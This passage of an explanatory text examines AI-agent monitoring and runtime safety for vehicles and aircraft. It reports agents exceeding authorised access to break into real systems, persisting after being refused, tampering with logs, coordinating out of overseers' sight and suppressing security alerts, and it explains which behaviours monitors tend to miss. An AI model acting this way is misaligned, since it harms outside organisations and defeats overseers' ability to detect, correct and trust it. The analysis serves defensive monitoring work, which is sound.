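Suppose it costs €20 for a clerk to check a payment and a missed fraud costs €9,000. Checking an alarm is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud exceeds 0.22 percent. The monitor with only 1 percent real alarms is therefore useful, because checking its alarms costs about €202,000 and could prevent €891,000 in losses. But this assumes that clerks examine the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. If they get tired and recognise fewer than 23 of the 99 frauds, the company loses money on the checks.

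*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same conflict for security teams: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting can provide more evidence, but it gives an intruder longer to act. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

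A system can reduce the harm from waiting by responding in steps. The payment software can hold a suspicious transfer for a few minutes on weak evidence and lock the account only on strong evidence. In a car, an unnecessary warning tone is less dangerous than unnecessary hard braking, so the tone can have a lower threshold, though too many tones will cause alarm fatigue. Uber's software could have sounded its alert when it began to suppress braking, which would have given the operator one more second of warning.

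## Why recording unsafe behaviour is not detecting it

Suppose the payment assistant has worked for a month and nobody at the company has heard of a problem. The software logs every action, so a manager might conclude that the assistant did nothing unsafe, because otherwise "we would have known". That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Recording: the log contains the unsafe event.
2. Evaluation: a person or program examines that part of the log.
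3. Criterion: the test they apply separates unsafe events from permitted ones.
4. Delivery: the verdict reaches someone or something able to act on it.
5. Timing: it arrives while there is still time to prevent the harm.

A complete log guarantees only that the recording premise holds, and a legal duty to keep logs does little to ensure the other four. If each premise holds in 90 percent of the cases where the ones before it hold, all five hold in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of cases. A perfect log would raise this only to 66 percent.

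The premises also determine how much a quiet month is worth as evidence. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the assistant would make an unsafe payment, and a 59 percent chance that the company would have heard of such a payment by now. After a month without news, the chance that it happened is

0.1 × 0.41 / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9) ≈ 4.4 percent

If nobody reads the log, the chance stays at 10 percent, however complete the log is.

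The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and a way to halt the agent as separate measures for organisations that use AI agents. Several incidents that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how an organisation can have logs but lack the other measures.

### Recording

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from the agents' actions, the messages they left for one another and their written reasoning, so their unsafe behaviour was largely recorded.

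According to OpenAI's technical report, agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automatic grader would not notice that they had cheated. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but a fully successful attempt might leave nothing to observe. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents had tried to tamper with their own records. He advises that a monitor should not depend on records that the monitored agent can edit, which is sound whether or not any attempt succeeded.

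People can also lose a record while repairing the damage. In early July, OpenAI took an internal service offline after the agents had compromised it, and the rebuilt version no longer contained the messages the agents had been exchanging there. According to the technical report, staff had first preserved the old storage. Without it, the investigators would have had less evidence.

A record that people are supposed to act on must also keep up with events. In 2012, software at the broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with faulty orders. The SEC found that the firm's risk screen fell behind when trading was heavy and then showed inaccurate figures. The faulty orders themselves made trading heavy that morning.

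### Evaluation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had transcripts of its hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these incidents dates from April.

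The evidence in the transcripts was plain. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and in all four the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. In another run, a model considered publishing a malicious software package and wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real computers.

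Nobody acted on these passages at the time, and the evidence from April went unexamined for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic began to search its transcripts on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier, not because of anything in its own records. The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day, they had identified all three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July.

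Reading a sample of the transcripts would not have been a reliable way to find the six runs, which made up about one in 23,500 of the 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reading every tenth transcript, or about 14,000 in total, would have had a 47 percent chance. To find events this rare, a program has to examine every run, and it needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful.

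Anthropic writes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, welcomed the quick review and disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack such monitoring (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

The gap may exist partly because the tests appeared harmless. Anthropic observes that an environment containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. Engineers who believe an environment is sealed have little reason to watch what happens inside it. The same mistaken belief can therefore leave the environment with neither a barrier nor the monitor meant to help when the barrier fails.

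The two attacked organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. The quickest detection came from PyPI, the public registry where the model had published its package. PyPI's security systems had no access to Anthropic's transcripts, but they examined uploads and automatically removed the package after about an hour.

### Criterion

A program that examines every run still needs a test that picks out the unsafe ones. An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, illustrates the difficulty. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public files from a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another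 Australian agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He added that there was no evidence of access to individuals' Medicare details.

Most of the agent's steps before the break-in would probably have looked like ordinary work. It looked for figures on medical spending, asked for data, was refused and went to another source, as human researchers do every day. A monitor that judged each step separately would have had little basis for flagging them. Detection would have required a criterion that could pick out unsafe behaviour among steps like these. The incident doesn't show that a monitor examined the steps and approved them, because the agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

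Arora told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat it as a red flag when an agent "was denied access, then tried a different way again". A rule about the order of events is easy to program, but as stated this one would also flag a lot of useful work. For example, if a supplier's website rejects the expired password used by a company's payment assistant, the company will want the assistant to find the same invoice in its e-mail.

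A narrower rule could forbid the agent to seek material from a source that has refused it. This rule would not flag the payment assistant, but it would have missed the case that Information Age describes, in which one agency refused the request and the agent then entered another agency's portal. Engineers could instead state the boundary directly and allow the agent to retrieve only public files. The monitor would then need a record of which files are public, and for someone else's portal only the owner can say with certainty. Arora says a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and warns that many organisations have never written that boundary down, so their monitors compare behaviour with a vague idea of what is good.

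Arora also names four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is especially likely to miss. An agent may make slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, use an authorised tool for an unintended purpose, or edit its own activity log. Several agents may also coordinate in a way that is visible only across the group. His example of such coordination is the Hugging Face incident, in which roughly 700 agents took part and, he says, none looked suspicious individually.

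OpenAI's later tests count against that example. Some of its products use a second model to review an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. According to OpenAI's technical report, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recorded run from the incident that was tested. These results are preliminary and come from the developer itself, but they suggest that a criterion for single runs would have caught many dangerous actions in this case. Such a criterion may still miss coordination between agents when each agent's share of the work is harmless by itself.

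### Delivery

At Knight Capital, the first three premises held, because a program detected the error and reported it in 97 e-mails to staff before the market opened. According to the SEC, the first went out at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the opening. The e-mails named the order router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the obsolete code that later caused the loss.

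Knight's staff also had time to act, but the messages were not meant as alerts and staff generally did not read them. They did not use the messages after the market opened either, when they were searching for the cause of the problem. The SEC says only that the messages gave Knight a "potential opportunity" to find and fix the fault. This caution seems right, because someone who opened one of the e-mails might have taken the word "disabled" as reassurance. Knight would have needed clearer wording as well as a person with a duty to respond.

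Verdicts have to reach software as well as people. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router, which kept sending new orders for them. Many of the resulting trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the router. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Knight knew how to build such a connection, because some of one trading group's strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

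In the Medicare incident, OpenAI found the break-in but had to report it to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notify the agency until 10 September, at least 29 days later. It sent the message to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

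Agents themselves can stop alerts from being delivered. According to The Standard, on 3 October 2026 an OpenAI agent working on an internal task suppressed automatic security alerts after interpreting an instruction not to send messages on the chat service Slack as applying to the alerts too.

### Timing

An alarm is in time if

evaluation delay + delivery delay + response time < time until the harm

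Everything on the left has to happen within a second or two for the delivery vehicle, but OpenAI had weeks in the Hugging Face case. The dates below come from OpenAI's own two accounts of the case.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to an internal OpenAI service | No recorded response |
| 12 May | Left a first message there, asking other agents for a missing file | No recorded response |
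| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal service, which failed | A second alert; staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the service offline and made repairs |
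| 7–8 July | Resumed exchanging messages and regained internet access | OpenAI had restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI computer cluster | A security alert at 12:03 UTC led to an investigation; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
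| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face |

When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, its own records could have explained it. The alert that led to the response came eight days after the break-in began and 68 days after the first message, an agent's note about a missing file. The longer figure is a little unfair as a measure of detection time, because the note would have been easy to dismiss and looks ominous mainly because of what came later.

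By contrast, the alert on 27 June was correct and reached people within a day, with two weeks left before the break-in. The staff who investigated it even recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board. They had enough information to intervene but did not judge it necessary. The Indian Express reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists wrong clearance by a human reviewer among the ways that monitoring an agent's actions can fail.

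Staff findings also failed to reach everyone who needed them. By 5 July, an internal team and the on-call responders had each seen the message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response were not yet aware of the board or the significance of the communication. They treated the service's failure as a security fault, repaired it and allowed the tests to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as describing several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

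The evidence for this early period is weaker than for the break-in itself. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account is the only source for what its staff saw in May and June. That account is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other signs.

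Even after the successful alert on 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the cloud storage OpenAI used for them. The response was too slow for these agents, though it would be quick for many human intruders.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and could have given an earlier warning. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

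This is a developer's estimate about its own product, made after the event. For its investigation, OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to adjust its monitors to catch more behaviour of the same kinds. A detector usually does well on the case its designers have just studied, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors would do in the next incident, which may look different. A replay of a known break-in also cannot show how often the same system would page staff about harmless runs.

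A page in the night would also have only alerted someone, who would then have had to act. The on-call staff in June had far more than a day to respond, but they let the test run. OpenAI has since changed the default: if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The rule will probably interrupt some harmless work, since most severe alerts may be false if real incidents are rare. Interrupting an internal test does little harm, because someone can restart it the next day.

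### What logs are good for

Investigators could reconstruct all of these incidents only because somebody, sometimes a third party, had kept records. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had known of the episode without disclosing it, so the researchers would have had little evidence if the wiki had not kept old versions. The edit history was also a record without evaluation. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so even a simple count of edits per day would have exposed the change.

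Logs can also reveal causes that an alarm cannot. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents therefore seem to have misbehaved mostly when they were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Developers can remove such tasks or train agents to give up on them, and an alert about network activity would not have suggested either change.

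A log can also be searched later using criteria that nobody had thought of when it was recorded, while a live monitor applies only the tests its designers had devised by then. The Medicare break-in came to light because OpenAI searched old runs with questions it had not asked in June. Companies can use this to argue for recording first and working out the criteria later, which is a fair argument for slow or reversible harms. If a company's bank can recall a transfer within two days, a clerk who checks every payment each evening will catch a fraud in time, so the log and the daily check together act as a detector. They no longer do if the bank shortens the recall period to an hour, because the evening check could come too late.

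Postponing the evaluation of recorded behaviour can be expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour involves 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The company has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. A monitor running at the time would also have cost money, but the organisations would have learned of the possible activity sooner.

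Finally, stored runs provide test data for new monitors, as OpenAI's replays illustrate. Suppose a monitor raises no alarm on the 141,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts in which the review found no break-in. If the runs are independent and the review missed nothing, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the monitor's false-alarm rate on similar runs is below about one in 47,000.

The same data give a much less precise estimate of the miss rate, because they contain only six break-ins. A monitor that caught all six could still miss up to 39 percent of such cases, at the same level of confidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because four of the six involved the same model attacking the same company in the same test.

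## Switching to a backup controller in time

A vehicle moving towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second may be only two seconds from hitting it, which is too little time for an operator to read an alarm and decide what to do. The response therefore has to be automatic, and engineers must work out in advance how early it should begin.

The best-known design for switching to a backup controller is the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) credits the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of its co-authors. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. In a Simplex architecture, the decision module is a monitor that selects, at each check, whether the primary or the backup controller's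 command takes effect.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. A decision module that always chose the backup controller would be safe but useless, like an instructor who never let the student drive. The hard part is finding a rule that leaves the primary controller in charge for as long as the backup can still take over safely.

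### The recoverable set

Suppose the decision module predicts the delivery vehicle's position a tenth of a second ahead and switches to the backup controller if the vehicle would hit the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, it would switch with 2 metres left, but the vehicle needs more than 30 metres to stop. The vehicle would already be in what Hobbs and colleagues call an inevitable collision state.

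The decision module therefore has to test whether the backup controller could still prevent a collision if it took over now. The states that pass this test form the recoverable set:

R = {x : φ(t, x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0}

Here A is the set of states that satisfy the safety invariant, and φ(t, x) is the state the system reaches t seconds after the backup controller takes over in state x.

The recoverable set depends on the backup controller as well as the vehicle. From 20 metres per second, a backup controller that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 33.3 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 3 needs 66.7. A vehicle 50 metres from an obstacle is therefore recoverable only with the harder braking. The largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel.

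At each check, the decision module predicts where the primary controller's command would take the system by the next check. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command passes. Otherwise, the backup controller's command replaces it. Under this rule, a system that starts in the recoverable set stays in it. The decision module blocks any command that would take the system out, and the backup controller takes over while the state is still recoverable and, by definition, keeps it recoverable. This holds for any primary controller, provided the decision module predicts correctly.

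### How early the vehicle has to switch

Suppose the delivery vehicle's backup controller can count on braking at 6 metres per second squared. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the measured position may be wrong by 2 metres. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle needs this much room:

| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
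| Travel before the brakes respond | 20 × 0.3 | 6 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 20² / (2 × 6) | 33.3 m |
| Travel between two checks | 20 × 0.1 | 2 m |
| Error in the measured position | | 2 m |
| Total | | 43.3 m |

The backup controller has to take over while the measured gap is still at least 43.3 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the switching distance is only 14.3 metres at 10 metres per second but 89 metres at 30.

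With one more second of delay anywhere between the sensor and the brakes, the vehicle travels another 20 metres before braking, which moves the switching point to 63.3 metres. If the engineers overlook that second and leave the switching point at 43.3 metres, the vehicle may have only 13.3 metres left for braking and hit the obstacle at 15.5 metres per second (56 km/h). In Tempe, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second in a car travelling at almost 20 metres per second.

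Slow detection has the same effect. If the switch had to wait for the cumulative-sum test to detect a slightly slippery road, the vehicle would need about another 55 metres, and more when the test takes longer than average.

### Predicting the recovery during the run

For a vehicle braking in a straight line, engineers can work out a short formula for the recoverable set before release. For a more complex system, such a formula may be impossible to find or may cover only a small part of the set. In that case, the decision module can simulate the backup controller from the current state many times a second and check whether the simulated recovery stays safe.

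The simulation only has to run until the system reaches a state where engineers know it can remain. For the vehicle, that could be a standstill, which it reaches after 3.3 seconds of braking. An aircraft can instead circle at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation handles changing surroundings better than a set computed in advance, but that small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the simulation runs.

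In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona, the pilot is the primary controller and the backup controller performs a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The system locates the aircraft by GPS and uses a digital map of the terrain, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during the manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground.

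The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said in a study that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them with no protection. The system therefore stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, switch the system off, or select smaller buffers for low flying.

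The designers also had to decide how late the manoeuvre should start. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that the automatic manoeuvre would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

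Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither count is dated, so the company's higher figure may be more recent. The Arizona recovery was the fourth confirmed save, according to *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016). The F-35 has carried the system since 2019.

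These saves are good evidence that a backup controller can work in real emergencies. They are not enough to calculate a miss rate, which also requires the number of crashes the system should have prevented but did not. The laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 deaths is a forecast of its potential.

Simulating a single recovery treats the measurements and the model as exact. Reachability analysis instead computes all the states the system could reach, given limits on the possible errors. Suppose the vehicle's braking could be between 5 and 7 metres per second squared, and its position could be wrong by 2 metres. Excluding the distance travelled during the response time, it would stop between 26.6 and 42 metres ahead. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, a simulation with 6 metres per second squared and no position error would show a safe stop, but the reachable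 set includes a collision.

Musau and colleagues used this method on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. Their software computes the car's reachable set, which is everywhere the primary controller's command could take it over a short period. It also computes a reachable set for another car, assuming that car keeps its speed and direction. If the first car's set overlaps an obstacle or the other car's set, the safety controller takes over.

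Such a test follows the primary controller's command and not the recovery, so how far ahead it looks is very important. At 20 metres per second, it would have to look at least 2.2 seconds ahead to detect the obstacle at 43.3 metres. The assumption about the other car is also optimistic, because a driver who brakes suddenly may end up outside the predicted set, where the guarantee does not apply.

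### Checking the plan instead of the controller

The original Simplex architecture requires engineers to prove before release that the backup controller works. This excludes neural networks and many optimisation methods, even where they would make better backups. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the proof by checking each plan that the backup controller produces. A check has four steps:

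1. The primary controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends with one that the system can repeat forever, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan, or computes its reachable set if there is uncertainty. If the plan is safe, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest.
4. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the decision module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

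Suppose the delivery vehicle is 60 metres from the obstacle, ignoring response time and position error. The primary controller proposes to hold the speed for a tenth of a second, and the backup controller then adds full braking. The vehicle would stop after 35.3 metres, so the decision module accepts the plan. At the next check, a fault makes the backup controller plan to brake at only 1 metre per second squared, which would take 200 metres. The decision module rejects this plan and follows the stored plan from the previous check. The vehicle brakes fully and stops safely about 25 metres short of the obstacle, although it could have driven on for a while.

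Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The first stored plan is safe, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong every time, but it requires a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a second theorem about when the primary controller stays in full control. Its commands must always be recoverable, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Few real components will meet these conditions perfectly, so engineers still have to test how often the system intervenes.

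In the first of two case studies, simulated robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Mehmood and colleagues cut both controllers' calculations short so that they would make mistakes. In a run with 12 robots, the decision module rejected 10 plans. All the robots still arrived, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units. With seven robots and uncertain measurements or movements, computing the reachable set took at most about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

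The other case study uses simulated F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft, so using it for larger groups is a severe test. The decision module has to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
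|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused much larger detours than necessary, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft closer to their intended routes. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

These results come from simulations, where the decision module can have a far more accurate model of the aircraft than it would have for real aircraft in changing wind. Computing time could also be a problem. On the laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, checking a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. The method would remain safe, because the aircraft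 would follow their stored plans, but the primary controller would have little influence. Sharing the work among several processors would help.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch from normal driving to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler response, in which a filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, it can be the gap d minus the braking distance:

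h = d − v² / (2b)

With v for the speed and b for the available braking of 6 metres per second squared, h is the vehicle's spare distance. The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The less spare distance remains, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The number α sets how fast the vehicle may use it up.

At 50 metres from the obstacle and 20 metres per second, the spare distance is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 metres. If α is 0.5 per second, it may shrink by at most 8.3 metres per second. Without braking, it would shrink by 20 metres per second, because the gap closes at that speed and the braking distance stays the same. Braking at a rate a reduces the braking distance by va/b, or 3.33a, metres per second. The filter therefore requires

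20 − 3.33a ≤ 8.3, so a ≥ 3.5 metres per second squared

If the primary controller is already braking this hard, the filter changes nothing. A Simplex decision module would not intervene for another 6.7 metres. The table gives the braking, in metres per second squared, that each method requires if the vehicle is still moving at 20 metres per second at the stated distance.

| Distance to the obstacle | Simplex, switching at 43.3 m | Filter with α = 0.5 | Filter with α = 2 |
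|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 m | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 40 m | 6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 33.3 m | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Passengers may prefer early braking, but a filter that starts braking more than 70 metres from every obstacle would make city driving very slow.

The function h in this example leaves out the response time, the interval between checks and the position error. A simple way to include them is to subtract from h the 10 metres they account for at this speed. This reduces the spare distance at 50 metres to 6.7 metres and raises the required braking from 3.5 to 5.

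The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory whose machines anyone can program over the internet, uses such a filter. Its staff could not verify every program users submit, so the filter adjusts the robots' movements, but only where they would otherwise collide. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this form of the method needs no separate backup controller.

The filter needs a suitable function h, which is often hard to find. The function must never lead the filter to require a command that the system cannot carry out. The vehicle's function meets this condition because the required braking never exceeds 6 metres per second squared as long as the spare distance is not negative. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) object in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the search for the best permitted command may also fail or take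 too long for a system with complicated dynamics. Engineers still need a fallback for that case.

### Handing control back

After an intervention, the decision module determines when the primary controller may resume. An unlatched design hands control back as soon as the state passes the test again. In a latched design, the backup controller keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as the system coming to a standstill or a person giving approval. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft will clear the terrain.

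Handing control back too early can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the delivery vehicle switches at exactly 43.3 metres and its brakes respond at once. After a tenth of a second, its speed is 19.4 metres per second and the gap is 41.4 metres. The switching distance at this speed is only 41.1 metres, so an unlatched decision module hands control back to the primary controller. The primary controller holds the speed, and a tenth of a second later the gap is 39.4 metres, which is too small. The backup controller then has to brake for about 0.8 seconds to regain the margin, and the cycle starts again.

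The vehicle would stop safely, but the ride would be unpleasant and the brakes would wear. In other systems, the alternation may be dangerous. Nesti and colleagues warn that it can make a system unstable if engineers do not handle it properly.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter test for handing back control than for taking over. If the vehicle has to regain 5 metres of margin before the backup controller hands back control, the backup brakes for about two seconds and slows the vehicle to 7.4 metres per second. This stops the alternation but makes the intervention much longer. Engineers can also set a minimum time between switches.

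Blending avoids the switch by mixing the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup controller as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues object that the commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into it.

Researchers disagree about whether barrier functions avoid chattering. Hobbs and colleagues list smooth intervention as an advantage, but Jäger and colleagues list chattering as one of the main problems, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the correction on and off. In the vehicle example, a 2-metre jump in the position error changes the required braking by 0.3 metres per second squared with α = 0.5 and by 1.2 with α = 2. The same jump at the Simplex switching point can change it by the full 6. The filter is therefore smoother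 than a switch, but a large α amplifies measurement errors.

### The cost of caution

A decision module's recoverable set must not contain any unrecoverable states, so engineers usually err on the side of a smaller set. If it is too small, the backup controller takes over when there is no danger. For example, the delivery vehicle needs 100 metres to stop on ice. Adding the same 10 metres for response time, checks and position error gives a switching distance of 110 metres, which is safe in all weathers but more than twice what the vehicle needs on a dry road.

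The calculation can also trigger the switch earlier than necessary. Reachability software usually encloses the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, at each step. The box also contains states that the system cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward, so the set keeps growing. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. A predicted set that is much too large will overlap with obstacles that the system would never hit.

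Jäger and colleagues reduce both kinds of caution by doing the slow calculations before release and choosing among the results during the run. They first prove that a backup controller stabilises the system from a small core of states. They then use reachability analysis to add states from which the system is certain to enter that core. They divide the possible conditions into narrow ranges and repeat both steps for each, which also limits the wrapping effect. During the run, the decision module assembles the recoverable set for the current conditions. The delivery vehicle would then use 110 metres on ice and 43.3 metres on a dry road, provided it can detect which surface it is on.

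Their design also has several backup controllers, and the decision module can switch between them during a recovery. This can enlarge the recoverable set, because one controller may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. The delivery vehicle could also steer around the obstacle if the next lane is free. Moving 3 metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 1.1 seconds, or 22 metres of travel, compared with 33.3 metres for braking.

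Fighter aircraft use a similar idea. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, but its counterpart for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. Under a popular rule described by Hobbs and colleagues, such systems wait until only one manoeuvre remains and then carry it out. This minimises unnecessary interventions, but leaves no alternative if the last manoeuvre goes wrong.

Jäger and colleagues tested their design in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, whose primary controller had learned from examples to follow a path. They report that the robot remained safe, even when they introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, but still less than a tenth of the time between commands. It matters more than the average because a single late decision can cause a crash.

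### Neural networks that are late or blind

Simplex protects a system against bad commands, but a neural network's command can also arrive late. Software and graphics chips for neural networks are designed for good average speed, so individual results may take much longer. The operating systems these networks run on are also large and exposed to attack. If the backup controller shares that operating system, the same crash or intruder can disable both the network and the backup.

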